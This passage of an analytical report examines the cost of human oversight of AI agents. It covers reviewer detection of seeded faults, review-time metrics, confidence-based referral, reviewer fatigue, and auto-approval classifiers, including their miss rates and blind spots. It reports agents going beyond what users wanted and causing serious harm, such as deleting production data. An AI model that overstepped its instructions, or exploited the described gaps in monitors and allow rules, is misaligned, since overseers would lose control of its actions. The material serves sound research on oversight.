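A simple self-rating did better. Those 16 people rated their own checking almost a full point higher, on a five-point scale, for the task in which they caught the fault. However, the rating was informative only when compared with the same person's other ratings, and people gave it after the task, when having just found a fault gave them good reason to feel thorough.

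The 39% detection rate depends heavily on which faults the researchers chose. Participants caught the refund fault in nine of 12 cases, but only one in 12 caught a fault that wrongly merged back-to-back classes in a timetable. The rate also rose from 28% in the first three tasks to 51% in the last three. Between the two sets, the researchers showed participants how their first solutions had done, and one participant began to suspect "a trap in the questions". The 28% is probably closer to what these people would catch without a warning.

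That extra care may not last. Participants resolved 12 of 24 silent faults that came straight after a visible failure, but only one of 11 when one correct task came in between. The second group had only six people, so this result is a reason to test for the effect rather than firm evidence of it.

### Whether longer reviews catch more

Participants spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they caught a silent fault and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they missed one. A manager might conclude that reviewers should spend five more minutes on each task.

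But timing stopped only when the participant handed in the solution, so the longer time includes the repair. Suppose two people each read the code for five minutes and only one notices the fault. The one who missed it is finished, while the other still has to correct the code and rerun the checks. The whole difference in time could come from work done after noticing the fault.

The link between time and success remained after the researchers controlled for the round, the position of the task and repeated measurements of the same people. These adjustments don't remove the time spent on repairs. People may also spend longer on code that already looks suspicious, in which case suspicion would explain both the longer review and the success.

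Comparing the tasks gives another reason for doubt. Participants spent an average of 8.7 minutes on the timetable task, where they nearly always missed the fault, and 6.1 minutes on the refund task, where they usually caught it. Dividing total time, including time spent instructing the agent, by faults resolved gives about 20 minutes per fault overall, but eight minutes for the refund fault and 104 for the timetable fault. Knowing what to look for seems to have mattered more than how long participants spent.

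A better test would randomly assign reviewers to spend at least five or at least ten minutes on each result, and record when they first report a fault. If the ten-minute group caught more faults, the extra time would be the likely cause.

### A faster interface that caught no more errors

Better tools might help reviewers more than extra time. Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues tested this in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026), using Magentic-UI, a research system whose agent browses the web and records its steps. They ran three studies, each with 12 employees of a large technology company.

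In the first study, people supervised several tasks at once using the existing interface. One task was to work out how much a family would save by buying annual passes to the Seattle Aquarium. Ten of 12 completed attempts gave a wrong answer, most often because the agent couldn't find the price of a child's ticket and estimated it. Half of the people affected noticed the estimate, but none of them got the correct answer. Participants found the record of the agent's steps long and repetitive.

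The second study compared three ways to summarize that record. A flowchart showed the agent's main actions, a written summary linked its claims to screenshots, and a specification listed the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. When the agent's answer was wrong, participants recognized this 39% of the time with the flowchart, 52% with the written summary and 65% with the specification. Participants also took the longest with the specification, at nearly nine minutes per task, compared with about six and a half for the others. The study tested each design on different tasks, which may explain some of these differences. People who accepted a wrong answer often said the agent's process had seemed reasonable, which may be why the flowchart did worst.

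For the third study, the researchers built a new interface that added the specification to the full record and linked each requirement to the evidence for it. Each participant judged four answers with the old interface and four with the new one, and half of the answers in each set were wrong. People took about 230 seconds to correctly identify a wrong answer with the new interface and 271 with the old one. The sample was so small that this difference could be due to chance.

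Overall accuracy rose from 73% to 77%, or from 35 to 37 correct judgments out of 48. Judging by the published averages, participants caught 13 of the 24 wrong answers with each interface, so the gain came from accepting two more right answers. Dividing the total time spent by the number of errors caught gives about 14 minutes per error with either interface.

Confidence did rise among people who accepted a wrong answer, from 3.6 to 4.8 on a seven-point scale. The researchers had prepared the new display by hand from the agent's account, so if the agent wrongly recorded a requirement as met, the participant saw a green check mark beside it. A team that judged this interface by speed and user confidence would probably adopt it, but would still miss almost half of the wrong answers.

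### What dashboards call review time

Software teams usually review code through pull requests, which are proposed sets of changes that reviewers discuss and then merge into the project or reject. The hosting service timestamps every step, so companies can calculate review times for thousands of changes, but these figures usually measure elapsed time rather than the time reviewers spend working.

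Apache DevLake's *PR Review Time* defines review time as the time from the first comment on a pull request to its merge. LinearB's *Review Time Metric* defines it in nearly the same way for a commercial product.

Dashboards can also leave out work that reviewers rejected. GitHub's *Add review cycles and time to adoption phases in the usage API* (2026) describes two metrics, the time until the first review and the number of reviews, that cover only merged pull requests. An hour spent reading and rejecting a change therefore adds nothing to either.

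*From Human-Centric to Agentic Code Review* (2026) uses another measure, the number of days until the final decision divided by the thousands of lines changed. A ten-line fix that waits a day for a decision scores 100 days per thousand lines, while a thousand-line change that waits a day scores one. If agents write longer changes, this calculation will make their work look quicker to review.

*Early-Stage Prediction of Review Effort in AI-Generated Pull Requests* (2026) counts comments and reviews instead, which is a closer measure of the attention people give. In its data, agents' pull requests tended either to merge immediately or to fail repeatedly, so an average would describe neither group well. A team should report the median and the slowest tenth separately.

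### One company's doubled review load

The best evidence on teams comes from a software company whose chief technology officer told engineers in June 2025 to use AI to double the number of pull requests they merged. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) analyzes 196,212 pull requests by 802 of the company's developers between January 2024 and April 2026. Pull requests grew to 3.1 times their early-2025 level, while the number of reviewers grew to only 1.5 times, so the load per reviewer roughly doubled.

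Reviewers handled the extra work mainly by approving more changes without comment. The typical reviewer kept commenting on about three pull requests a month, while their silent approvals roughly doubled. Across the company, the share of pull requests with a comment from a human reviewer fell from 39% to 21%, and the share with any human review fell from 89% to 68%. By the end, AI reviewers covered 84% of pull requests. The pattern fits reviewers who had run short of time, though a silent approval can follow careful reading.

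He and colleagues also compared pull requests that the company had labeled as AI-authored with others by the same developer in the same month, adjusting for size. After the mandate, the AI-authored pull requests took about 20% longer from the first human review to the merge and received 9% more human comments, but they didn't go through more rounds of review. The researchers interpret this as more engagement by reviewers rather than more rework by authors. The 20% is an increase in elapsed time, so part of it may be waiting. The company chose which changes to label, so the labeled ones may differ from the others in ways the adjustment missed.

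The company's overall delivery times later improved because more changes skipped review with written human comments. Among pull requests that received such a comment, the slowest tenth took at least 63 hours from first commit to merge before the growth, at least 114 at the peak and still around 73 in 2026. The company-wide figure alone therefore gives the false impression that reviewers had caught up.

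Rework after acceptance did not rise suddenly. The share of pull requests that reversed an earlier change declined slightly. In the two weeks after an AI-authored change merged, its author was no more likely to submit a bug fix than a new feature. These measures are rough because a team can fix a fault without reversing the whole change, and some faults take months to appear.

### Agents' pull requests on GitHub

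Data from public projects is broader but less consistent. *On the Use of Agentic Coding* (2025) found that projects accepted 83.8% of agent-assisted pull requests, compared with 91.0% of those written by people, after similar review times. According to *Predicting Acceptance and Review Effort in Human and Agent Pull Requests* (2026), 54.9% of the accepted ones were merged without further changes. That could mean the code was good or that nobody reviewed it closely.

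Acceptance rates vary with the sample. *VeeReview* (2026) cites a rejection rate of 46% for fixes proposed by agents in AIDev, a large public dataset of pull requests. Rejection doesn't always mean the code was faulty, because someone else may already have made the same change. Rejecting a change also tends to leave little record of the reviewer's work. *Reviewing Beyond the Change* (2026) summarizes research in which reviewers closed most rejected pull requests without commenting on any specific line.

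Studies disagree about how often people review agents' work. *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (2026) found no recorded review for 61% of agents' pull requests in popular projects. Of those with a recorded review, 59% were reviewed only by other agents. But a project's maintainers can read a change without leaving a comment. *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (Agarwal, Miller and colleagues, 2026) counted only merged pull requests and found that the share with no human review fell from over half in mid-2025 towards 14% by early 2026, about the same as for pull requests written by people.

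The results also depend on how the person who started the agent is classified. That person was the only one to examine 40% of agents' pull requests. Agents' work gets more independent review than human work if that person counts as an independent reviewer, but less if they count as the author. A team has to choose between these classifications before it compares the two kinds of work. Counting the person as the author is safer when the team wants to know whether someone uninvolved in the work saw the code.

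Studies also disagree on comment counts. Agarwal and colleagues found less discussion of agents' pull requests, while *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026) reports more comments on them, though with negligible effect sizes. Automated reviewers could account for some of the disagreement, since bots wrote about half of all comments at the company that He and colleagues studied. *Human-AI Synergy in Agentic Code Review* (2026) reports 11.8% more rounds when people review AI-generated code, which adds about a fifth of a round to a base of 1.76. A round in that study is an exchange of comments, which may not involve any correction.

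None of these counts shows how much work maintainers do to understand a change that arrives without an explanation. In *Who Pays the Review Cost?*, Rahman, Alam and colleagues (2026) surveyed 239 people in 31 countries who had experience of code review. Respondents' willingness to review an AI-written pull request depended on whether it had a limited scope, a stated reason, evidence of testing and a person who would answer questions and look after the code later. When these were missing, the reviewer had to supply them. The survey recorded opinions, not time spent, but it suggests measuring the time reviewers spend working out what a change is for separately from the time they spend looking for faults.

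Open-source maintainers also can't control how many people send them such work. Rahman and colleagues cite an analysis of 294 projects that found growing pressure from contributions and a merge rate for one-time contributors that was 18% lower than the researchers would otherwise have expected. Under those conditions, maintainers spend more of their time on changes they never use.

### The 91% rise in review time

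Articles about AI and programming often repeat the claim that AI increases review time by 91%. The number comes from a 2025 report on the "AI productivity paradox" by Faros, a company that sells software for measuring engineering teams. According to Faros' *Frequently Asked Questions*, the report used records from more than 10,000 developers in 1,255 teams. Faros calculated the percentage change between each team's two quarters of lowest AI tool use and its two quarters of highest use.

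This comparison has no control group. Use of AI was growing, so the high-use quarters mostly came later, and any other changes in the meantime, such as new hires or larger projects, could have affected review times. Faros also reported only the measures that had a statistically significant correlation with AI use, which makes large changes more likely to appear in the results.

The figure is even weaker evidence about agents, because most developers in the data used only autocomplete, which suggests code as they type. Faros doesn't define review time, so the 91% could refer to hours of work or hours of waiting, although the data sources make waiting far more likely. The average pull request also grew by 154%. Taken at face value, the two figures imply that review time per changed line fell by about a quarter.

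Faros' *The Acceleration Whiplash* (2026) reports a larger increase, based on data from 22,000 developers. Median time in review rose by 441.5% between low and high use of AI, and the average rose by about 200%. These times come from project-tracking systems, so they are also elapsed times. Agents opened fewer than 1% of the pull requests on their own. Faros warns against reading the two reports as a precise trend because they cover different samples, so the figures don't show that the increase grew from 91% to 441.5% in a year.

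The two reports support the conclusion that changes waited longer for approval as teams used more AI, but they don't show that people spent 91% more of their working time on review.

The 2026 Faros report's results on rework are much worse than those of He and colleagues. It found 54% more bugs per developer and more than three times as many incidents, such as outages, per merged pull request. Differences between the companies studied may explain part of this gap. Differences in the measures may also contribute, since a company can have more incidents without reversing more changes. Faros also found a ninefold rise in deleted code relative to added code, which it acknowledges could reflect wasted work or a useful clean-up of old programs. To measure rework, a team has to link each repair to the change that made it necessary.

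### A protocol for a team

A team can collect its own figures in about two months, with four weeks of timed reviews and 30 days of follow-up.

1. Select results at random as soon as the agent finishes, before anybody has looked at them. Keep rejected and abandoned work in the sample, and record the type of task and the size of the change.
2. Ask reviewers to start a timer when they open the work, pause it when they leave and mark the moment they first find a fault. Record repair time separately, and check a few reviews against screen recordings.
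3. Count a round each time a person sends the work back, and note whether the reason was a fault, a missing explanation or a change of mind. Leave out comments by bots.
4. Add seeded errors that pass the automated tests to some of the results, and make sure that this code can't be merged. Use several kinds of fault. With 60 seeded errors and a detection rate of 40%, the margin of error runs from about 29% to 53%.
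5. For 30 days after each acceptance, record every reversal, bug fix or incident that somebody can trace to that result, and how many minutes people spent on it.
6. Report minutes per result, rounds, detection rate and rework together, along with the share of work that no person reviewed. Calculate minutes per fault caught from ordinary results only, because seeded errors add to the number of faults there are to find.

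## Deciding what should be referred to a person

A team can reduce the oversight burden by asking people to review fewer of an agent's actions and results. The share sent to a person is the referral rate. To set this rate, the team needs to know how well it can pick out the cases most likely to be wrong and how well reviewers handle the cases they get. The most detailed study so far measures the first but assumes a value for the second.

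### Two agents with almost equal accuracy

*READY or Not* (Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), a study mainly from the AI data company Scale AI, presents a method for calculating how much human review an agent needs to reach a chosen level of reliability. The researchers tried it on 750 medical audit cases. In each, an agent searched a patient's record to answer a question, such as whether someone in intensive care developed a kidney injury within 48 hours of a CT scan. The agent could answer yes or no, or conclude that the data was missing or ambiguous, and it had to state its confidence as a percentage.

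OpenAI's GPT-5.4 and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5 were almost equally accurate working alone, answering 72.8% and 72.5% of cases correctly. But to reach a reliability target of 76%, the method referred 39.2% of GPT-5.4's cases to a person, compared with 29.6% of Sonnet 5's. In the 375 cases used for the final test, GPT-5.4 needed 147 reviews, about a third more than the 111 for Sonnet 5. Ranking the agents by accuracy alone would not show this difference in human work.

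Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.4 differ in how well their confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. In pairs of one right and one wrong answer from the same agent, Sonnet 5 was more confident in the right one about 68% of the time and GPT-5.4 about 60%, counting ties as half. Guessing would give 50%, so neither agent judges its own answers well, but Sonnet 5's modest advantage saved a lot of reviewing.

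### From confidence to a referral curve

The calculation needs a set of cases with known answers.

1. Run the agent on every case, and record its confidence and whether it was right.
2. Sort the cases from most to least confident.
3. Pick a threshold. Accept the answers at or above it without review, and refer the rest.
4. Calculate how often the agent and the reviewer together would end up with the right answer.
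5. Repeat this for every possible threshold and plot reliability against the referral rate.

Step 4 uses this formula:

*R* = *c* × *a* + (1 − *c*) × *a*<sub>h</sub>

Here *R* is the overall reliability, *c* is the share of cases accepted without review, *a* is the share of those that are right, and *a*<sub>h</sub> is the share of referred cases that are right after review. For Sonnet 5, *c* was 0.704 and *a* was about 0.837. The researchers set *a*<sub>h</sub> at 0.9, which gives an *R* of 0.856.

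That is well above 76% because the method is cautious. Chatrath and colleagues chose each threshold on half of the cases, where they required 81% reliability, and tested it on the other half, where the lower end of the margin of error had to reach 76%. The agent GLM-5.2 failed the second test because, with 10.9% of its cases under review, its estimated reliability was 76.2% but the lower end was 72.5%.

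Referring a random fifth of Sonnet 5's cases would bring it to 76% on average, if reviewers get 90% right, so it could reach that level with less review than 29.6%. The benefit of ranking by confidence is easier to see at the 81% level that the researchers used to choose thresholds. With random referral, a person would need to review almost half of either agent's cases to reach 81%. Ranking cut this to about 30% for Sonnet 5, but only to about 39% for GPT-5.4.

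The curve can also have large steps, because agents tend to repeat a few confidence values. Gemini 3.1 Pro gave only five different values, and the only threshold that met the target meant referring every case. Qwen-3.7-Plus was as accurate as MiniMax-M3 and ranked its answers better. But 61.9% of Qwen's cases needed review, compared with 33.9% of MiniMax's, because Qwen's nearest usable threshold overshot the target by 11 points. A team choosing between agents should therefore compare them at several targets.

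Ranking answers by confidence misses the mistakes an agent is confident about. About 16% of the Sonnet 5 answers accepted without review were wrong, or 11 of every 100 cases overall. A team using this method should also review a small random sample of the accepted answers. Otherwise it won't notice if the agent's confidence becomes less informative, for instance after a model update.

The amount of review also depends on what counts as success. When the researchers counted serious faults in the agent's method as failures, even if the answer was right, the referral rates rose to 46.9% for GPT-5.4 and 41.6% for Sonnet 5, roughly halving the gap between them.

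### The assumed reviewer

No clinician reviewed the referred cases, so the 90% is an assumption, and the comparison between the two agents depends heavily on it. The table shows the referral rate each agent needs to reach the 76% target if reviewers are better or worse than assumed.

| Assumed share of reviews that end up right | GPT-5.4 | Sonnet 5 |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 68.8% | 41.6% |
| 90% | 39.2% | 29.6% |
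| 100% | 27.2% | 25.6% |

With perfect reviewers, the two agents need almost the same amount of review, but with 80% accurate reviewers, the amounts differ by 27 points. Less accurate reviewers improve each referred case less, so the team has to refer more cases to reach the same target. With 80% accurate reviewers, no agent in the study met a target above 77.5% unless a person reviewed every case.

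The formula also applies one reviewer success rate to every referred case. But cases that an agent is unsure about may be harder for people too, and a reviewer who sees a plausible wrong answer may accept it. Chatrath and colleagues acknowledge that reviewers' success may change with the threshold, and their method can use measured results where a team has them.

They also calculate the minimum reviewer accuracy each arrangement needs to pass. Sonnet 5's threshold would pass if reviewers got 67.7% of referred cases right, while GPT-5.4's would need 80.5%. A team can have its reviewers judge a sample of referred cases with known answers and compare their score with this minimum. The sample should arrive at the pace of ordinary work, because the method does not account for reviewers becoming less accurate over the day.

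### Reviewers who tire

*Oversight Has a Capacity* (Turan, 2026) drops that last assumption. It combines measurements of how a language model judges risky actions with a simulation of a tired reviewer, and its best-known result comes from the simulation.

Turan, an independent researcher, collected 125 actions that a coding agent might take, many of them deliberately hard to judge. Turan labeled 42 as safe, 52 as needing approval and 31 as ones to block. A language model then labeled the same actions while playing three reviewers: one cautious, one pragmatic and one strict about compliance. Agreement among the three reviewers, measured by Fleiss' kappa, was 0.52, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The pragmatic reviewer called 87 actions safe, and the cautious one called 45 safe.

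These were three sets of instructions to a model, written to produce different attitudes to risk, so 0.52 is not an estimate of how often human supervisors agree. The disagreement still matters, because a team can't calculate the share of dangerous actions it refers to a person until it has decided which actions are dangerous. Two or three supervisors should label the same sample separately before anyone picks a threshold.

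Turan also had a language model score each action's risk from 0 to 100. A threshold low enough to refer every dangerous action referred practically every safe one too. That result is specific to this scorer and this difficult set, but it shows how a weak ranking gives people more actions to review.

In the simulation, a reviewer catches every dangerous action until the number of reviews reaches their capacity. Each review after that lowers the chance of catching one by two percentage points, to a minimum of 20%. A reviewer with a capacity of 25 reviews reaches this minimum at the 65th review.

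| Reviewer's capacity | Safest referral rate | Dangerous actions let through at that rate | Let through if everything is referred |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 reviews | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 reviews | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 reviews | 72% | 22% | 39% |

Safety rises with the referral rate at first and then falls. Even the most tired simulated reviewer catches a fifth of the dangerous actions they see, so referring one more dangerous action helps in itself. But every referral uses up some of the reviewer's attention, and past a certain point the extra referrals are mostly safe actions that make later reviews worse.

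Turan says this pattern follows from the assumed fatigue and is not a finding about people. If real reviewers declined more slowly, or recovered after a break, referring every action might be safest. The rates of 64% and 72% are also no guide for ordinary work, because two thirds of the actions in this set counted as dangerous. Where dangerous actions are rare, most additional referrals would be of harmless actions, so the best rate could be far lower. Some decline is plausible, since Anthropic's paid testers refused fewer dangerous commands later in their sessions, but nobody has measured how the decline depends on the referral rate.

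### Multiplying the two rates

The share of dangerous actions that a person stops is the share referred to them multiplied by the share of those that they catch. In this invented example, a team ranks each day's actions by risk and refers the riskiest 10, 50 or 200 to a person.

| Referrals a day | Share of dangerous actions referred | Share of those that the reviewer catches | Share caught overall |
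|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 40% | 80% | 32% |
| 50 | 90% | 50% | 45% |
| 200 | 100% | 15% | 15% |

The team catches the most at 50 referrals, even though the reviewer catches a larger share of what they see at 10 and sees more at 200. Going from 10 to 50 referrals increases the team's total as long as the reviewer catches more than about 36% at 50, while going from 50 to 200 would increase it only if the reviewer still caught more than 45% at 200.

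Fifty referrals a day may still be too many, given the time they take. If each takes 30 seconds to answer and two minutes to recover from, going from 10 to 50 adds 100 minutes a day and catches another 13% of dangerous actions. If agents attempt one dangerous action a week, the team would spend about 64 hours for each additional one it caught. That would be justified only if a missed action would do very serious harm.

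To fill in such a table, the team has to measure each column separately. For the second column, careful reviewers can label a random sample of all the agent's actions, including those that nobody referred. If dangerous actions are too rare for that, the team can run known dangerous examples through the ranking and see how many reach a person. For the third column, the team can plant dangerous commands while randomly varying the number of referrals from week to week, because it can't use a detection rate measured at 10 referrals a day to predict what the same person would catch at 200.

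### Ways to ask less often

The simplest method is an allow-list, which names actions the agent may take without asking. It works well for narrow, repetitive actions such as running a project's tests, but people often write much broader rules. Anthropic reports that, as of June 2026, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had created an allow rule for shell commands. It puts rules that allow any command at 5%, and rules that are nearly as broad, such as one that allows anything run through Python, at 43%. Anthropic doesn't make clear whether these are shares of all users or only of those with a rule, but broad rules are common either way.

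*Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) reports the same habit at OpenAI, where a sizable minority of users in internal traffic let the company's coding agent, Codex, run any command beginning with "python". A rule like this reduces the number of prompts only by removing the check.

Approving a plan replaces many small decisions with one larger one. Claude Code users reject plans far more often than permission prompts, but a plan doesn't list every command, and the agent may run into something the plan doesn't cover. According to Anthropic's documentation, a person who approves a plan also chooses whether to review each edit or let the agent continue in auto mode, so the plan may be the last thing they examine before the work is finished. A team could test plan approval by planting a dangerous step in some plans and recording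 how many supervisors object.

Batching requests saves recovery time and suits changes that can wait, such as edits that the agent makes in a separate copy of the files and a person reviews together before they become permanent. It can't protect against actions that take effect immediately, such as sending a message. Reviewers may also pay less attention to later items in a batch, which a team can check by varying where it places the seeded errors.

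A sandbox limits what the agent can reach, for example by allowing it to change files in only one folder and blocking most internet access. The agent can then work inside those limits without asking for permission. Anthropic calls this approach containment and contrasts it with supervising each action. Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* reports that sandboxing reduced permission prompts by 84% in the company's internal use.

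A sandbox doesn't become less reliable over the day, as a tired reviewer does, but an agent can still damage the files it is allowed to change. Someone also has to adjust the sandbox's limits whenever a task needs a new tool or website, and a team should subtract that time from the time it saves on approval prompts.

Automated checks can handle the requests that remain. OpenAI's Auto-review uses a second agent to judge any action that would go beyond Codex's sandbox. Trębacz and colleagues illustrate the effect with 10,000 actions from internal use, of which 9,280 stayed inside the sandbox. The other 720 would each have interrupted a person under manual approval. Auto-review approved 713 and denied seven. After four of the denials, Codex found a safer way to continue, and after the other three it stopped to ask the user. Overall, OpenAI estimates that Codex stops for approval about 200 times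 less often with Auto-review than in manual mode.

This is a large reduction in requests, but it doesn't show how many of the 713 approved actions a careful person would have refused. In a separate test, Auto-review denied 90.3% of artificial examples of an agent overstepping its instructions. It also approved 99.1% of sampled requests that users had approved in real work. That suggests it rarely blocks actions that users would allow, but agreement with users is weak evidence of safety when users approve nearly everything.

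### When auto mode asks a person

Claude Code's auto mode takes a similar approach. According to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, the agent can normally read files, search, and edit the project's own files without further checks, because people can see and undo those edits later. A second AI model, the classifier, must approve most other actions, including many shell commands.

The classifier makes a quick first pass that leans towards blocking, then reasons more carefully about anything it flags. In Anthropic's tests, the second pass cut wrongful blocks from 8.5% to 0.4% of 10,000 real actions. But the full process missed 17% of 52 real cases in which Claude had gone beyond what the user wanted, compared with 6.6% for the first pass alone. With so few cases, the true miss rate for the full process could plausibly be anywhere from roughly 9% to 30%. In most of the misses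 that Anthropic examined, the classifier had identified the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it. These results date from March 2026, and Anthropic has strengthened the check since.

When auto mode blocks an action, it usually doesn't interrupt anyone. The agent receives the reason and looks for another way to do the task, or asks the user. The user also gets a notification and can approve the blocked action from a list. According to Anthropic, permission prompts return after three blocks in a row or 20 in a session, and approving the prompted action restarts auto mode. Some actions always need a person's approval, and users can add others.

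People therefore mostly see actions that the classifier has blocked or that somebody marked for review beforehand. If the classifier wrongly allows an action, even an attentive supervisor won't be asked about it. A team can reduce this risk by requiring approval for the few actions that could do the most damage. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production systems, the live systems that customers depend on.

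Auto mode also encourages Claude to keep working without asking clarifying questions. If Claude asks fewer questions after a team switches to auto mode, the reason may be this instruction rather than clearer tasks or a better agent.

The number of blocks is hard to interpret too. At Gusto, a payroll software company, about 10% of sessions included a block, which Anthropic presents as evidence that the check is useful. But if the classifier wrongly blocks 0.4% of harmless actions, a session of 26 harmless actions has about a 10% chance of at least one block. Someone would have to examine a sample of the blocks to find out how many were justified.

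An outside comparison found a smaller benefit from auto mode than Anthropic's own tests did. *Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) recorded harm in 14.8% of benchmark tasks with auto mode and 19.7% with no approval, although it used a different company's model as the classifier.

### Serious harm in flagged sessions

Anthropic has also compared auto mode with manual approval in real use, based on sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged for review. It used only accounts that had agreed to share their data. A model graded each session for the severity of any harm and for how explicitly the user had asked for the action. Harm was counted as serious, such as deleting rows from a production database, if it scored at least 7 out of 10. Among flagged sessions, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested,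 compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. The rate was also higher with manual approval at every other level of severity that Anthropic tested.

This is better evidence about everyday work than an experiment with paid testers, but flagged sessions are not a random sample. In an invented example, each mode has 100,000 sessions. The safety systems flag 1,000 manual sessions, of which 6.3% (63) contain serious harm, and 3,000 auto mode sessions, of which 2.4% (72) do. Auto mode then has the lower percentage but more harmful sessions. This could happen if a blocked attempt was enough to get an auto mode session flagged. To rule this out, Anthropic would have to publish the total number of sessions and the number flagged in each mode.

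Users also chose their own mode, since auto mode was optional at the time. Anthropic had already warned that auto mode was no substitute for careful review on high-stakes systems. People who followed that advice would have used manual approval for the work most likely to cause serious harm, which would make auto mode look safer than it is. But auto mode sessions may have been longer, with more chances for something to go wrong, which would have the opposite effect.

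The grading is also uncertain, because a model had to infer from each session what the user wanted, and Anthropic doesn't report how often people agreed with the model's grades. Anthropic also doesn't report the number of sessions, so outsiders can't calculate a margin of error. The gap is large enough to take seriously, but it doesn't establish that switching to auto mode would cut a team's serious incidents by more than half.

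### A fair before-and-after test

A team that switches to an automated check and compares this month with last month can't separate the effect of the switch from the effects of new models and new projects. It can avoid this by having each developer spend two weeks with the automated check and two weeks with the old process, in a random order, while keeping the model version and sandbox the same. The team should exclude the first two days after each switch, while people get used to the change. If developers can't switch back and forth, the team can at least choose at random which groups switch first.

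Auto mode suspends the broadest allow rules and restores them when the user leaves it, so a developer with such a rule may face fewer checks in manual mode than in auto mode. A test that keeps everyone's existing rules shows what would happen if the team switched. To find out whether people or the classifier make better decisions about the same actions, the team has to remove the broad rules from manual mode first.

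The team should insert dangerous test actions as if the agent had proposed them, before any rule or automated check applies. The log can then record whether an allow rule let each one through, the classifier blocked it or a person refused it. If the team inserted them only by changing the text of permission prompts, the test would miss every action that no longer triggers a prompt. The dangerous actions must never run. The team should also insert harmless actions that look alarming, to measure how often each mode blocks useful work.

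The main results to compare are human minutes per finished task, the share of planted actions stopped, the share of harmless actions blocked and the amount of later rework. The minutes should include time spent on rules and on recovering from wrongful blocks. People should also grade a random sample of all sessions without knowing which mode was on, because looking only at flagged sessions would repeat the problem with Anthropic's comparison.

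Real incidents will usually be too rare to settle the question. If one session in 1,000 causes serious harm under manual approval and the new check halves that rate, the team would need about 47,000 sessions in each mode to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Tests with planted actions can be much smaller, but their size depends on how large a drop in the detection rate the team would accept. If both modes really stop 80% of planted actions, about 90 planted actions in each mode would usually be enough to rule out a drop of 15 percentage points, while ruling out a drop of five points would take around 800.

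## Working out how many agents one person can supervise

One person has time to supervise more agents when those agents refer fewer decisions to people. Fan-out is the number of agents or machines that a person can supervise at once. Researchers first developed the calculation for people who control several robots, and its simplest version needs only two measurements.

### Neglect time and interaction time

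Olsen and Goodrich, in *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions*, imagined a simple robot that travels in whatever direction the user sets until it reaches a tree or a rock. The user can ignore the robot while it is moving. Neglect time (*NT*) is how long a machine works acceptably without anyone's attention. Interaction time (*IT*) is how long a person then needs to get it going again. Olsen and Goodrich preferred the term "interaction effort" because people spend much of this time thinking, which is hard to observe.

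Suppose an agent works alone for 20 minutes and then needs four minutes of attention. It takes up four minutes of every 24, or a sixth of the supervisor's time, so one person could in principle supervise six such agents. The general formula follows from the same steps:

share of attention per agent = *IT* ÷ (*NT* + *IT*)

fan-out = (*NT* + *IT*) ÷ *IT* = *NT* ÷ *IT* + 1

The "+ 1" is the agent that the supervisor is dealing with while the other five work.

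Fan-out depends on both the machine and how people control it. *Validating Human–Robot Interaction Schemes in Multitasking Environments* (Crandall, Goodrich and colleagues, 2005) used neglect tolerance to study how a robot's autonomy and interface determine the operator's free time. In the example, either doubling *NT* to 40 minutes or halving *IT* to two minutes raises the fan-out from six to 11.

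These two improvements can have different effects on output. If each stretch of work needs four minutes of attention, a supervisor can handle at most 15 stretches an hour, however many agents are running. Halving *IT* raises that limit to 30, but doubling *NT* leaves it at 15, so output rises only if the agent gets more done in each stretch. Olsen and Goodrich pointed out that slowing a robot down increases its neglect time. Slowing an agent down would raise the fan-out in the same way without finishing any more work.

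### Adding waiting time

The basic formula works only if each agent needs help just as the supervisor becomes free. M. L. Cummings and P. J. Mitchell, in *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs* (2008), added the time that drones spend waiting, *WT*:

fan-out = *NT* ÷ (*IT* + *WT*) + 1

With three minutes of waiting, the example becomes 20 ÷ 7 + 1, or about 3.9, so the supervisor can handle fewer than four agents instead of six.

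Cummings and Mitchell separated the waits by cause. A drone might wait while the operator worked out what it had been doing, while the operator dealt with another drone, or because the operator hadn't noticed that it needed help. In their simulation, including these waits reduced the predicted capacity by up to 67%, mostly because of the waits the operator hadn't noticed. Even when the drones acted on their own unless the operator objected, the waits reduced it by 36%. That arrangement resembles auto-approve, which removes most requests but doesn't ensure that the supervisor notices when an agent needs help.

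The formula counts each minute an agent waits as a minute of the supervisor's work. That is reasonable when the supervisor is trying to remember what the agent was doing. It is less reasonable when the agent is waiting in a queue, because the supervisor is then working with another agent, whose interaction time already includes those minutes. The result is therefore better used as a cautious planning figure than as a strict limit. A team can find out which kind of waiting it has by recording when each agent stopped, when the supervisor opened its message and when the supervisor replied.

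### Why queues lengthen near full use

Agents don't stop at neat intervals. Several may need help at once, and then none for ten minutes. If requests arrive at random and take varying amounts of time to answer, queueing theory gives a simple formula for the average wait:

wait = *IT* × *u* ÷ (1 − *u*)

Here *u* is the share of the supervisor's time that requests take up. With an average *IT* of four minutes, the wait is four minutes when *u* is 50%, 16 minutes at 80%, 36 minutes at 90% and 76 minutes at 95%. Waits grow this fast because supervisors can clear a backlog only in their spare time. At 90% they have six spare minutes an hour to catch up after a burst of requests, and at 95% they have three.

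This formula suits requests that keep arriving however long the queue is, such as code from agents that start new jobs on a schedule. If each agent stops until it gets an answer, the queue grows more slowly, because a stopped agent can't ask for more. Engineers use a standard model of this second case for one mechanic looking after several machines. The table shows its results for the example, with *NT* averaging 20 minutes, *IT* averaging four minutes and both varying at random.

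| Agents | Supervisor busy | Average wait | Agents working at any moment | Requests answered per hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 32% | 0.7 minutes | 1.6 | 4.9 |
| 4 | 60% | 2.6 minutes | 3.0 | 9.0 |
| 6 | 81% | 5.7 minutes | 4.0 | 12.1 |
| 8 | 93% | 10.4 minutes | 4.6 | 13.9 |
| 12 | over 99% | 24 minutes | 5.0 | 14.9 |

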